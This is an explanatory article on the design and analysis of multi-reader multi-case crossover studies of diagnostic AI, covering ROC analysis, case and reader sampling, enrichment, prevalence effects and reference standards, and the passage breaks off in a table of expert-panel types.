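# Multi-reader multi-case crossover studies of diagnostic AI: design, analysis and reporting

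## What a multi-reader multi-case crossover study measures

In a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, several clinicians each interpret many patient cases, and researchers score their answers against an independent finding of what each patient had. Developers of diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) run these studies to learn whether clinicians diagnose more accurately with a tool than without it. In a crossover study, every clinician interprets cases both with and without the tool, so researchers can compare the same clinician's answers under the two conditions. The method began in medical imaging, and most examples still come from that field, but it suits any task in which someone examines a patient's data and makes a diagnosis.

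A *reader* is a clinician who interprets cases in the study, and a *case* is one patient's images or other diagnostic data. A *condition* is a way of reading the case, not a disease. In the unaided condition the clinician has only the case, and in the aided condition the clinician also has the AI tool's output. The *reference standard* is the best available determination of whether the patient has the disease, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's verdict. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (2014) describes a common arrangement in which the same radiologists assess the same patients and only the diagnostic test differs.

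### Three comparisons

An MRMC crossover study compares clinicians' AI-aided readings with their own unaided ones. Testing the software alone can't replace this comparison, because an AI tool can be very accurate without making its users more accurate. In a stand-alone test, researchers run the software over a set of cases with no clinician involved and score the output. They can then compare that score with the scores of unaided clinicians to see whether the software outperforms them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review from June 2026, counted 67 diagnostic studies that compared people working alone with people working with AI. In 42 of them, the same clinicians worked both ways or several readers took part, and 36 of the 67 also reported results for the AI alone.

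One study of MRI scans for stroke, *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (2026), reports figures for all three comparisons. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases called positive, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases called negative.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 94.1% | 50.0% |
| Five readers, unaided | 74.6% | 88.8% |
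| Five readers, aided | 90.6% | 84.0% |

On its own, the software found far more of the strokes than the readers did, but it also raised a false alarm on half of the 80 stroke-free scans. Nobody could have predicted the aided readers' results in the bottom row from the two rows above. Aided readers picked up most of the extra strokes but called only 13 of the stroke-free scans positive on average, compared with 9 when unaided, so they must have dismissed most of the software's 40 false alarms. By contrast, in a crossover study of chest radiographs by Lemke and colleagues (2026), AI made readers faster but no more accurate, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*.

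### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 wrist radiographs, and the reference standard shows a fracture in 20 of them. Four things can happen to a case, and a 2×2 table counts them:

| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader says fracture | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Reader says no fracture | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity and specificity come from the columns. The reader found 16 of 20 fractures, a sensitivity of 80%, and cleared 72 of 80 intact wrists, a specificity of 90%. The predictive values come from the rows and give the probability that a given reading is right, which is what a patient would want to know. The positive predictive value is 16 out of 24, or 67%, and the negative predictive value is 72 out of 76, or 95%.

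Predictive values depend heavily on how common the disease is. If the same reader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, reads 1,000 radiographs of which only 20 show a fracture, the reader still finds 16 but now raises 98 false alarms, and the positive predictive value drops to 14%. This is a problem for MRMC studies, because researchers often include a larger share of diseased cases than occurs in practice (*enrichment*) so that readers see enough of them. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that sensitivity and specificity do not change when enrichment alters only the proportion of diseased cases. Reader studies therefore rely on those two measures.

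Metz (2006), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, notes that the measures stay the same only if the reader keeps the same criterion for calling a case positive, and a radiologist who expects many fractures may change that criterion. Metz also rejects the percentage of correct answers as a measure, because calling every patient healthy is 99% accurate when 1% of patients have the disease.

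### The ROC curve and the area under it

Metz imagines two equally skilled radiologists reading mammograms. One recommends a biopsy at the slightest suspicion, the other only when fairly sure. The first will find more cancers but also send more healthy women for biopsy. Their sensitivities and specificities differ because each uses a different *threshold*, the level of suspicion at which a reading becomes positive. An AI tool may change a reader's threshold, improve the reader's ability to tell cancer from normal tissue, or both, and a study cannot separate the two effects using a single pair of sensitivity and specificity values.

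Researchers get round this by asking for a rating of suspicion instead of a yes or no. Take six wrist radiographs and a scale from 0 to 100. The reader rates the three with fractures 80, 70 and 40, and the three without 60, 30 and 10. Anyone can then apply each possible threshold to the ratings afterwards:

| Positive if the rating is at least | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1/3 | 0 |
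| 70 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 60 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 40 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 30 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

The false-positive rate is the share of disease-free cases called positive, or one minus specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, row by row, starting from the corner where both are zero. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of diseased from disease-free cases. Here it is 8/9, or about 0.89.

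The AUC is the probability that the reader rates a random diseased case above a random disease-free one. In this example, pairing each fractured wrist with each intact one gives nine pairs, and the fractured wrist has the higher rating in eight of them. In the ninth, the fractured wrist is rated 40 and the intact one 60. Metz also interprets the AUC as sensitivity averaged over all specificities, and as specificity averaged over all sensitivities.

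An AI tool might make the reader more suspicious of every case, adding 20 points to all six ratings. The order of the cases would not change, so neither would the AUC. But at a fixed threshold of 50, sensitivity would rise from 2/3 to 1 and the false-positive rate from 1/3 to 2/3. If the tool instead drew attention to the subtle fracture and raised only its rating, from 40 to 65, all nine pairs would be ordered correctly and the AUC would rise to 1, a real gain in discrimination.

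The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones no clinician would use. Metz warns that when two ROC curves cross, the one with the larger area can be lower in the clinically relevant range. It therefore helps to report sensitivity and specificity alongside the AUC.

The three comparisons can give different results, as they did in *Development and evaluation of a deep learning-assisted diagnostic support system* (2026), a study of bleeding inside the skull on 100 CT scans. For bleeding within the brain tissue, five radiographers had AUCs between 0.885 and 0.953 unaided and between 0.966 and 0.983 aided. All five improved but remained below the AI alone, at 0.993. For subdural bleeding, between the brain and its outer covering, two of the aided radiographers had higher AUCs than the AI alone, at 0.966. For extradural bleeding, just inside the skull, one radiographer's AUC fell from 0.973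 without the tool to 0.943 with it.

### Why one reader or a handful of cases will not do

If that last radiographer had been the only reader, the tool would have appeared to do harm in extradural bleeding. The stroke study has a milder version of this problem. One reader's AUC rose by 0.16 with AI and another's by 0.04, although both used the same software on the same scans.

Readers differ widely in accuracy even without AI. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) had 28 radiologists in Spain read the same 200 mammograms. Sensitivity ranged from 63% to 97% and specificity from 34% to 85%. Different thresholds explain some of this variation, since the readers who found more cancers often raised more false alarms too, but they do not explain all of it. The seven radiologists who rarely read mammograms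 found about as many cancers as the 21 who read them routinely (sensitivity 84% against 85%) but raised more false alarms (specificity 56% against 66%), which points to weaker discrimination.

Results also depend on the cases. Only 30 of those 200 women had cancer, so missing one tumour lowered a reader's sensitivity by more than three percentage points. The difficulty of the cases matters too. If every fracture in a study is obvious, all readers find them unaided and the tool cannot help. If the few subtle fractures happen to be ones the software detects, the tool looks better than it is. Adding cases does not make up for having too few readers, because a thousand cases read by one radiologist give a precise estimate of that radiologist's performance but little information about other radiologists. Petrick and colleagues therefore want both readers and cases to represent the populations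 they come from, and a statistical analysis that allows for variation in both. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025) cites the statisticians Hillis and Schartz, who advise using at least four readers, and preferably more.

The crossover deals with one part of this variation. Each reader works under both conditions, so much of the difference between readers in skill, or in how readily they call a case positive, drops out of the comparison. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), for instance, randomised 68 participants into two groups of 34. One group worked first without AI and then with it, and the other worked in the reverse order, with a gap of 28 days (the *washout*) between sessions. Reversing the order for half the participants keeps the effects of practice or fatigue from being mistaken for an effect of the AI. A drawback of the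 design is that participants must come back for a second session. In this study 17 did not, which left 51 for the analysis.

### From radar screens to deep learning

The history of the method starts with variation among readers. Krupinski (2017), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, recounts that soon after the Second World War, researchers tried to find out which of four X-ray techniques was best for tuberculosis screening. They could not tell, because radiologists disagreed so much with one another, and with their own earlier readings, that this variation hid the differences between techniques. Until then, people had assumed that all radiologists would see the same thing in the same image. ROC analysis, which engineers and psychologists had developed in the early 1950s to evaluate radar operators, offered a way to measure how well readers distinguished diseased from healthy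 cases separately from how readily they called a case positive. Lee Lusted brought it into medicine in the 1960s.

An ROC curve describes one reader's performance on one set of cases. Statisticians didn't work out how to generalise from several readers and a sample of cases at once until the 1990s. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published a method in 1992, and Obuchowski and Rockette published another in 1995. Methods derived from each are still in use.

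Computer aids for radiologists were developed in the same years. Attempts at fully automatic diagnosis in the 1960s and 1970s had failed, partly for lack of computing power, and in the mid-1980s a group at the University of Chicago turned to software that would assist the radiologist. Giger, Chan and Boone (2008), in *Anniversary Paper*, date the first ROC study of radiologists with and without such an aid to 1990. The radiologists looked for clusters of microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can signal breast cancer. The program found 87% of the clusters and marked an average of four false ones per image, yet the radiologists detected clusters significantly more accurately with it. An aid can be less accurate than the radiologist and still help, provided it marks findings the radiologist misses. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial system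 for screening mammography.

MRMC studies were well established before deep learning reached radiology. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues reviewed those published from 2005 to 2013 in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (2014). According to Zhao, Packer and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), many early deep learning papers instead compared the algorithm with clinicians. That comparison is of limited clinical use when a clinician will still make the decision, and researchers have since moved towards MRMC designs. Their review covered 34 MRMC studies of cancer imaging, 23 of which used convolutional neural networks. The median study had 5.5 readers and about 160 cases. Across the 23 studies with usable data, pooled sensitivity was 67% unaided and 79% aided,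 and pooled specificity was 82% unaided and 87% aided. There were concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies.

### Between stand-alone testing and clinical trials

Metz describes six levels for judging a diagnostic test, from lowest to highest: technical quality, diagnostic accuracy, effect on the physician's thinking, effect on treatment, effect on the patient's health, and value to society. Reader studies assess diagnostic accuracy, the lowest level that involves human observers and, in Metz's view, often the highest at which rigorous methods are practicable.

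Stand-alone testing usually comes first, since running the software on thousands of cases takes little effort once the reference standard exists. In work on AI for prostate MRI, the PI-CAI study first showed strong stand-alone performance. Consultant360 reported that a follow-up crossover study on 360 examinations then found that readers were more accurate with the AI than without it, and that the less expert readers gained the most. Such a study still takes place in laboratory-like conditions. Readers often see only the images, without the patient's history or other tests, and disease is more common among the cases than in a clinic. Petrick and colleagues explain that these choices isolate the effect of the AI rather than measure clinicians' absolute performance in the real world.

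To measure how AI affects patients' outcomes, researchers have to study it in clinical use. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document on computer-assisted detection, lists field tests and randomised trials among the possible designs but notes that they may need an impractically large enrolment when the disease is rare. The MASAI trial of AI in Swedish breast screening, for example, randomised 105,915 women. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports that the rate of invasive interval cancers, those that surface between screening rounds, was 16% lower with AI than with two radiologists reading without it. A reader study could not have produced that result, because its readers interpret past cases and cannot change what happened to those patients.

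Few tools get a trial of that size. *Evaluation of AI-assisted medical image interpretation*, the COMET Initiative's registry entry for an Oxford-led project that began in June 2026, describes the MRMC study as "the established interim step" before deployment and the main evidence behind many regulatory and purchasing decisions. The project's investigators consider diagnostic accuracy necessary but insufficient, since two equally accurate tools may change clinicians' behaviour in different ways, with different risks to patients. They plan to agree by July 2028 on what else these studies should measure.

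## Choosing the cases and the readers

The results of a reader study apply only to patients and clinicians like those who took part, so researchers have two samples to plan. FRACT-AI, a study of fracture detection in English emergency departments, makes a good worked example because both its plan and its results are public. Novak, Hollowday and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, set out to have 18 clinicians read the same 500 radiographs, first without AI and then, after a month's washout, with BoneView, a commercial program that marks suspected fractures. They planned the samples like this:

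| Decision | Choice in FRACT-AI |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults who came to an emergency department with a suspected fracture of a limb, the pelvis or the back |
| Source of cases | One hospital trust, in Oxford |
| Exclusions | Children, skulls, necks, follow-up radiographs, obvious fractures |
| Mix | 250 radiographs with a fracture, 250 without |
| Quotas | Wrist and hand 150, hip and pelvis 130, foot and ankle 96, spine 42, knee 42, shoulder 20, elbow 20 |
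| Readers | 18, from four hospital trusts: one junior, one mid-career and one senior clinician from each of six professions |
| Practice | Five images before each round |

### Defining the patients

Researchers begin with the *intended-use population*, the patients for whom the manufacturer offers the tool. The FDA recommends sampling both diseased and normal cases from it. In FRACT-AI, the normal cases came from people whose injuries had raised suspicion of a fracture. Radiographs of healthy volunteers would have been easier to identify as normal, making the readers' specificity look too high.

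Inclusion and exclusion rules then narrow the population. Some exclusions matter little. Novak and colleagues left out children, whose fractures differ from those of adults, and skull and neck injuries, for which doctors often prefer CT. They also left out obvious fractures, defined as those with more than 5 mm of displacement or shortening or more than 5° of angulation. Excluding obvious fractures has a larger effect, because patients with them come to emergency departments and readers rarely miss them. Without those patients, the readers' sensitivity will be lower than in practice, and the AI has more room to improve it.

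### Sites and scanners

The FRACT-AI readers came from several hospital trusts, but every radiograph came from Oxford. The study's entry in a public trial registry, ISRCTN's *FRACT-AI* (2024), calls it multicentre, which is true only of the readers. The entry names five trusts, while the protocol names four. Recruiting readers from several hospitals brings in clinicians with different training and habits, but it adds no information about other hospitals' patients or X-ray machines. If BoneView performed badly on images from a make of machine that Oxford does not own, a study with 180 readers would be no more likely to detect the problem than one with 18. Novak and colleagues aimed to include mobile and fixed machines from several vendors, but set no quotas for them.

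AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* describes another fracture study that took the opposite approach. Researchers collected 500 consecutive cases from each of three hospitals, in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and four clinicians at each hospital read their own hospital's cases with and without AI. The study therefore included three sets of patients and machines and three groups of clinicians. But if the AI had helped less in one country, the researchers could not easily have told whether the cases or the clinicians were responsible. To separate the two, at least some readers have to read cases from another site.

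FDA asks for both a clinical and a statistical justification for combining cases from several hospitals into one analysis. Clinically, the hospitals should apply the same inclusion rules and reference standard to patients who come for similar reasons. A manufacturer that submits foreign data must also explain why the disease, medical practice and clinicians' competence in that country resemble those in the United States. Statistically, researchers can estimate the effect of the AI at each site and check whether the estimates differ by more than chance, because an average of a large gain at one hospital and no gain at another describes neither hospital. Each site should also supply cases both with and without the disease. If one hospital supplies the fractures and another the intact bones, readers and software may respond to differences in how the hospitals' images look instead of to the fractures.

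### Consecutive, random and stratified samples

The simplest way to avoid hand-picking is to take every eligible patient over a fixed period. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, did this for children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones fragile. They took all limb and pelvis radiographs from 13 months at one London hospital, which gave them 107 examinations of 48 children. Even without enrichment, 61% of the examinations showed a fracture, because fractures are so common in these patients. However, the mix of cases in a consecutive sample depends on which patients attend. Here 93 of the examinations were of legs and only 6 of arms, so the study provides little evidence about arms.

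Drawing a random sample from a complete list of eligible patients also avoids hand-picking. In a stratified sample, researchers divide the list into groups and decide how many cases to take from each. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* combined two of these methods by taking all 129 eligible cancers from a six-year period and drawing 129 benign cases at random.

Quotas guarantee that each type of case appears, but researchers have to choose their sizes. Novak and colleagues based theirs on a report about missed fractures by NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the English health service. Wrists and hands therefore make up 30% of the set and elbows 4%, regardless of their shares of routine radiographs. Overall sensitivity calculated from this sample gives most weight to the body parts where mistakes have led to claims. To estimate sensitivity in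 a typical department, researchers would have to reweight the body parts to match its workload.

The team found the fractures first and then matched the normal radiographs to them by age and sex within each body part. Hip fractures mostly happen to old people, so without matching, a reader could do fairly well on hips just by noticing which bones looked old. The published protocol describes a search through radiology reports to fill the quotas but gives no rule for choosing among eligible cases, so some hand-picking was possible.

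### Separating test cases from training data

Software may do better on images from its own training set than on new ones, so the FDA wants test cases that were not used to develop the tool. This is harder to check for a commercial product. Gleamer trained its product BoneView on 500,000 radiographs from 22 radiology departments, according to *Artificial intelligence-guided distal radius fracture detection on plain radiographs*. Outside researchers usually have to rely on the manufacturer to identify the hospitals and patients behind the training images. Pauling and colleagues, who tested a different product, got the age breakdown of its training data only by writing to the company.

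Researchers often separate the study cases from the training data by date or by hospital. Separating by date works only if the periods do not overlap. The breast ultrasound researchers chose cases from 2015 to 2020 to separate them in time from the training data, but developers had collected training data through 2019, so only the last year of cases was clearly later. Taking cases from a hospital that contributed no training data is safer, and it also tests the software on images from unfamiliar equipment. Whatever the method, all of a patient's images have to go in the same set, because two radiographs of the same wrist are nearly the same case.

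### Selecting cases by how the AI performed

Researchers may choose cases because clinicians find them hard, but they should not choose cases because the AI did well on them. FDA advises against enriching the case set based on the device's performance.

Excluding cases that the AI got wrong inflates its measured benefit. Suppose a hospital has 100 subtle fractures, and unaided readers find 60 of them. The AI marks 50 of those 60, plus 20 that the readers miss. If readers accept every correct mark and otherwise keep to their own answers, sensitivity rises from 60% to 80%. If the researchers drop the 30 fractures that the AI missed, readers find 50 of the remaining 70 unaided, or 71%, and all 70 with the AI. The gain grows from 20 points to 29. Removing the scans on which the AI raised false alarms would inflate the gain in specificity in the same way. Researchers sometimes add AI errors on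 purpose to study how clinicians respond to bad advice, but the average accuracy in such a study no longer estimates accuracy in practice.

Exclusions can unintentionally have a similar effect. In *Developing an artificial intelligence tool for detecting fractures of child abuse*, researchers ran BoneView on skeletal surveys, the sets of radiographs that doctors take of a child's whole skeleton when they suspect abuse. They left out the frontal chest, skull and abdomen views because the software could not recognise them. That is reasonable in a pilot study, but rib and skull fractures would show on those views, so the measured sensitivity applies to the limbs, not to a suspected abuse case as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric and Adolescent Fracture Detection*, a review of 11 studies, found that several had excluded limbs in plaster and metaphyseal corner fractures, which are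 small breaks near the ends of growing bones. Eight of the 11 used cases from a single centre.

A tool that cannot process a scan cannot help the clinician read it, so the fairest approach is to keep such scans in the study and count the failures. Novak, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, plan to do this in a trial of another fracture tool with about 45,000 patients. They will report how many radiographs within the tool's intended use it failed to process.

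### What enrichment and stress testing save

Few studies could do without enrichment. In the American trial DMIST, which compared digital with film mammography, 0.8% of the women with dense breasts had cancer. At that rate a reader would have to interpret 12,500 mammograms to see 100 cancers, and do so twice in a crossover. If the set is enriched so that half the cases are cancers, 200 mammograms are enough. DMIST enrolled 49,528 women, which Gallas, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, consider too expensive for a single manufacturer. Enrichment is one of several ways to make a study of a rare disease more efficient. *Development of practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low-prevalence situations* (2019) describes six designs, some of which reduce the number of patients who take the test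 and others the number who need the reference standard. A reader study mainly uses clinicians' time, and enrichment greatly reduces the amount needed.

*Stress testing* adds cases that are harder than usual. FDA gives the example of small polyps in a study of software that detects polyps of all sizes. It encourages the practice because help matters most on hard cases and a study with many of them can be smaller. However, such a study does not measure the average benefit.

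Suppose readers find 95% of plain fractures and 60% of subtle ones, and the AI raises the second figure to 80% while leaving the first alone:

| Share of fractures that are subtle | Unaided sensitivity | Aided sensitivity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 92% | 4 points |
| 50% | 77.5% | 87.5% | 10 points |
| 100% | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

The rows have the same readers and software and differ only in the *spectrum* of disease, which is the range of forms and severities among the cases. *Spectrum bias* is FDA's term for the error that arises when a study leaves out part of that range. FRACT-AI is a stress test that leaves out obvious fractures.

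### The prevalence effect

Enrichment can also lead readers to call more doubtful cases positive, which is the change of criterion that Metz warned about. FDA calls the resulting error *context bias*. Several experiments have looked for this shift.

Willis (2012), in *Empirical evidence that disease prevalence may affect the performance of diagnostic tests*, studied a British emergency department where radiographers put a red dot on any radiograph that looked abnormal to them before a junior doctor read it. Of the radiographs with a dot, 77% were abnormal, compared with 13% of the rest. The doctors had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 56% with the dot, compared with 78% and 92% without it. Both pairs of values lay close to a single ROC curve, which suggests that the doctors had changed their threshold but not their ability to tell normal from abnormal. However, the dot was a hint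 about an individual radiograph as well as a sign that abnormalities were common. Radiographers also probably marked the abnormalities that were easier to find.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, avoided both problems by using the same mammograms twice. They slipped 50 cancers and 50 normal cases into the daily work of 14 American radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that about 1% of the women screened had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The setting changed along with the prevalence, so something else about the laboratory may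 have contributed to the results. Evans and colleagues think low motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists missed more cancers when they believed they were reading for real patients.

Gallas and colleagues kept the setting constant. They ran five laboratory studies with mammograms from DMIST, each with 20 radiologists, and varied the share of cancers. In two of the five, nearly all the cancer-free cases were ones that had looked suspicious enough in DMIST for a radiologist to want more tests. The results for digital mammograms are below, with DMIST's own in the last row:

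| Share with cancer | Cancer-free cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6% | Mostly unsuspicious | 68% | 61% | 0.70 |
| 26.6% | Mostly unsuspicious | 72% | 59% | 0.72 |
| 45.6% | Mostly unsuspicious | 75% | 53% | 0.71 |
| 26.1% | Suspicious | 71% | 41% | 0.65 |
| 45.2% | Suspicious | 75% | 36% | 0.63 |
| 0.8% (DMIST) | Ordinary screening | 57% | 91% | 0.78 |

As the proportion of cancers increased, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, but the AUC hardly changed. Including cancer-free cases that were harder to tell from cancer lowered the AUC. The laboratory results differed far more from DMIST's than from one another. Prevalence can't account for all of that gap, because the DMIST radiologists had earlier mammograms for comparison and read differently processed images.

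A stable AUC did not guarantee the right answer either. In DMIST, the AUC for women with dense breasts was 0.11 higher with digital mammography than with film. In all five laboratory studies it was slightly lower with digital, though none of the differences was significant after correction for five comparisons. Gallas and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the image processing and differences in the statistical analysis.

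The shift varies between experiments. In *Hip fracture or not*, specialists called fewer fractures when fractures were rare, as expected, but doctors with little experience of hip radiographs called more. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. The effect therefore seems to depend on the readers and the difficulty of the cases, so researchers cannot simply subtract it from a result afterwards.

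The breast ultrasound researchers told their readers that about half the cases were cancers, to limit the distortion. Knowing the prevalence stops readers from applying a threshold suited to a different population, but it doesn't restore the threshold they would use in a clinic. Gallas and colleagues also described the prevalence to their radiologists, whose thresholds still shifted.

In an AI study, the aided and unaided readings use the same cases, so the effect of prevalence on readers partly cancels out in the comparison, but some may remain. Readers who expect a fracture in every second radiograph will miss fewer and raise more false alarms when unaided, which leaves the AI fewer misses and more false alarms to correct. The FRACT-AI results fit this pattern. The results summary in the ISRCTN registry entry, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on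 the diagnostic accuracy*, reports that with BoneView, sensitivity for any abnormality rose by 3.9 points (82.8% to 86.7%) and specificity by 7.5 points (82.9% to 90.4%). The balance could differ in a department where fractures are less common.

### Small subgroups

A study with 250 fractures may still contain only a handful of a particular kind. Suppose it has ten elbow fractures and the AI detects nine. The sensitivity is 90%, but how uncertain is it? The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 71% to 109%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval behaves better with small numbers. For a proportion p out of n cases, with z = 1.96, its limits are

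(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If the software detects 9 of 10 elbow fractures, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its sensitivity is 60% to 98%, so it might miss two in five of these fractures or almost none. If it detected 90 of 100, the interval would narrow to 83% to 94%.

More readers cannot make up for the missing cases. Twenty clinicians reading ten elbow fractures produce 200 readings, but still of ten fractures.

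FRACT-AI included only six cases with dislocations, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. BoneView's sensitivity for them was 66.7% (interval 22.3% to 95.7%), which corresponds to four detected out of six. The 18 readers made 108 aided readings of these cases, but the interval for their average sensitivity of 82.4% still ran from 65% to 100%. Their average without the AI was 86.1%, and the data are compatible with anything from a 21-point loss to a 14-point gain when using it.

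Many images from the same patient create a similar problem. The 206 fractures in the study by Pauling and colleagues came from 48 children, and several fractures in one child's unusual bones provide less information than the same number in different children.

Gallas and colleagues suggest that each reader see at least 20 positive and 20 negative cases across the whole study. A reader who finds 18 of 20 fractures has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 70% to 97%. FDA expects a subgroup to be large enough for a significance test only if the manufacturer wants to make a claim about it. For rare findings, meeting that expectation means seeking out those cases and setting a quota for them before the study begins.

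### Readers as a sample

The FDA warns that a few readers with similar training, such as readers all from one clinic, may not represent the people who will use the tool.

The benefit of AI depends on the reader's experience. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies, found that AI raised sensitivity from 73% to 87% overall, and by 21 percentage points among junior clinicians. A team that recruits mostly trainees will therefore tend to report a larger gain than one that recruits consultants, even with the same software and cases.

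In FRACT-AI, profession made more difference than seniority. These are the average AUCs for each group of three readers, from ISRCTN:

| Profession | Unaided AUC | Aided AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency physicians | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.078 |
| Emergency nurse practitioners | 0.863 | 0.919 | 0.056 |
| Trauma and orthopaedic surgeons | 0.861 | 0.912 | 0.051 |
| Physiotherapists | 0.895 | 0.919 | 0.024 |
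| Radiologists | 0.921 | 0.938 | 0.017 |
| Reporting radiographers | 0.919 | 0.925 | 0.006 |

Across all 18 readers, the AUC rose by 0.038. The average gain would have been about 0.06 if the team had recruited only the first three professions, and under 0.02 with only the last three. The overall figure is an average over an equal mix of six professions, which few emergency departments have. A hospital thinking of buying the software would do better to look at the results for the groups who read its radiographs at night. But each profession had only three readers, one at each level of seniority, and Novak and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between professions may lack statistical power.

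How readers are recruited also matters. The FRACT-AI team sought volunteers who had shown a commitment to professional development and research and could stay for the whole study. These volunteers may be more careful than their colleagues, or keener on new technology. The team also excluded radiologists who specialise in bones and joints, which suits a tool for front-line staff. The registry entry gives the final enrolment as 16, but the posted results show 18 readers, a discrepancy that matters because each reader represents a profession at one level of seniority.

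Readers also need training on the tool. FDA recommends explaining how the device works and having readers practise on normal and abnormal cases from outside the test set. In FRACT-AI, readers practised on five images before each round. That is enough to learn how to operate the software, but probably not how far to trust it. The software, BoneView, was right on about 88% of cases, both with and without an abnormality. If the practice images were typical, a reader had roughly an even chance of seeing no mistakes in the five. Clinicians who use the tool every day would see many of its mistakes and might come to rely on it more selectively. But a study that coached readers for hours would be a poor guide to what a hospital should expect if its staff get a ten-minute introduction. FRACT-AI did not exclude readers who had used fracture software before, so some may have started with more experience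 than others.

### Reusing a test set

A good case set is expensive, but reusing it for each new version of the software risks gradually fitting the software to those cases, even if developers never train on them. Imagine ten versions of a program, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, tested on the same 100 cancers. Chance alone will move each result by about three points. If the versions err independently, the best of the ten will score around 95% on average, even though it is no better than the others. Real versions share many errors, which makes the inflation smaller, but it grows with every round.

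FDA discourages reusing test cases once developers have retrained the algorithm. If only the display has changed, such as the style of the marks, it may be enough to test the same cases with new readers who don't know the earlier results. A company that still wants to reuse cases after retraining should draw them at random from a larger collection that keeps growing, limit how often each case can be used, and retire images from outdated equipment. It should let the developers see only summary results, not the images, and log each use. FDA also asks for separate results on the reused and new cases. A higher score on the reused cases suggests that the developers have tuned the software to them.

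Reusing cases can be worthwhile when the earlier readings are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, British breast screening staff read ten sets of 60 mammograms for routine quality assurance. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports how an AI performed on the same 600 cases in 2023, compared with the clinicians' existing answers, so nobody had to read the cases again. Such a comparison is sound only if the developer had not already used those mammograms to train the software or choose between versions. The oldest mammograms were also about 11 years old by then, so researchers would need to check that they resemble the images screening units produce today.

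## Establishing the correct answer and scoring the readings

Before researchers can score any readings, they have to establish which patients have the disease. The FDA accepts several kinds of evidence for this reference standard and asks manufacturers to justify their choice. Each has its own weaknesses:

| Source | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy or laboratory test | Usually the closest to certainty | Doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect, and a needle can miss a tumour |
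| Follow-up | Covers patients who never had a biopsy | Disease may stay hidden until follow-up ends, or begin after the scan |
| Another imaging test | Can reveal disease that the first test does not show | Makes errors of its own |
| Expert panel | Can judge any case | Experts disagree, and can all be wrong together |

Many studies combine several sources to establish the correct answer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a study of 220 women, pathology confirmed the cancers and two years of normal follow-up confirmed their absence. Two radiologists then outlined the tumours together, guided by MRI scans and large pathology slices.

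The choice of source also affects what sensitivity means. A biopsy can prove a cancer that no reader could have found because it does not show on the mammogram. A panel looking only at the same mammogram would call the woman healthy, so the same readings can have a lower sensitivity against biopsy than against a panel. It helps if panel members have more information than the readers. In the study of fragile bones by Pauling and colleagues, the two consultants who set the reference standard, unlike the seven readers, knew why each child had come for a radiograph and could look at earlier images.

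### How panels decide

Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2024), in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, reviewed 318 studies that relied on panels, most often of three experts. They sorted the panels by how they reached a verdict:

| Panel | Procedure | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Experts judge alone, and a rule such as a majority vote combines their answers | 33% |
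| Consensus | Experts discuss every case | 27% |
| Staged | Experts judge alone, then discuss the cases they disagree on | 11% |
| Tiebreaker | Experts judge alone, and another expert settles disagreements | 8% |
| Unclear | | 21% |

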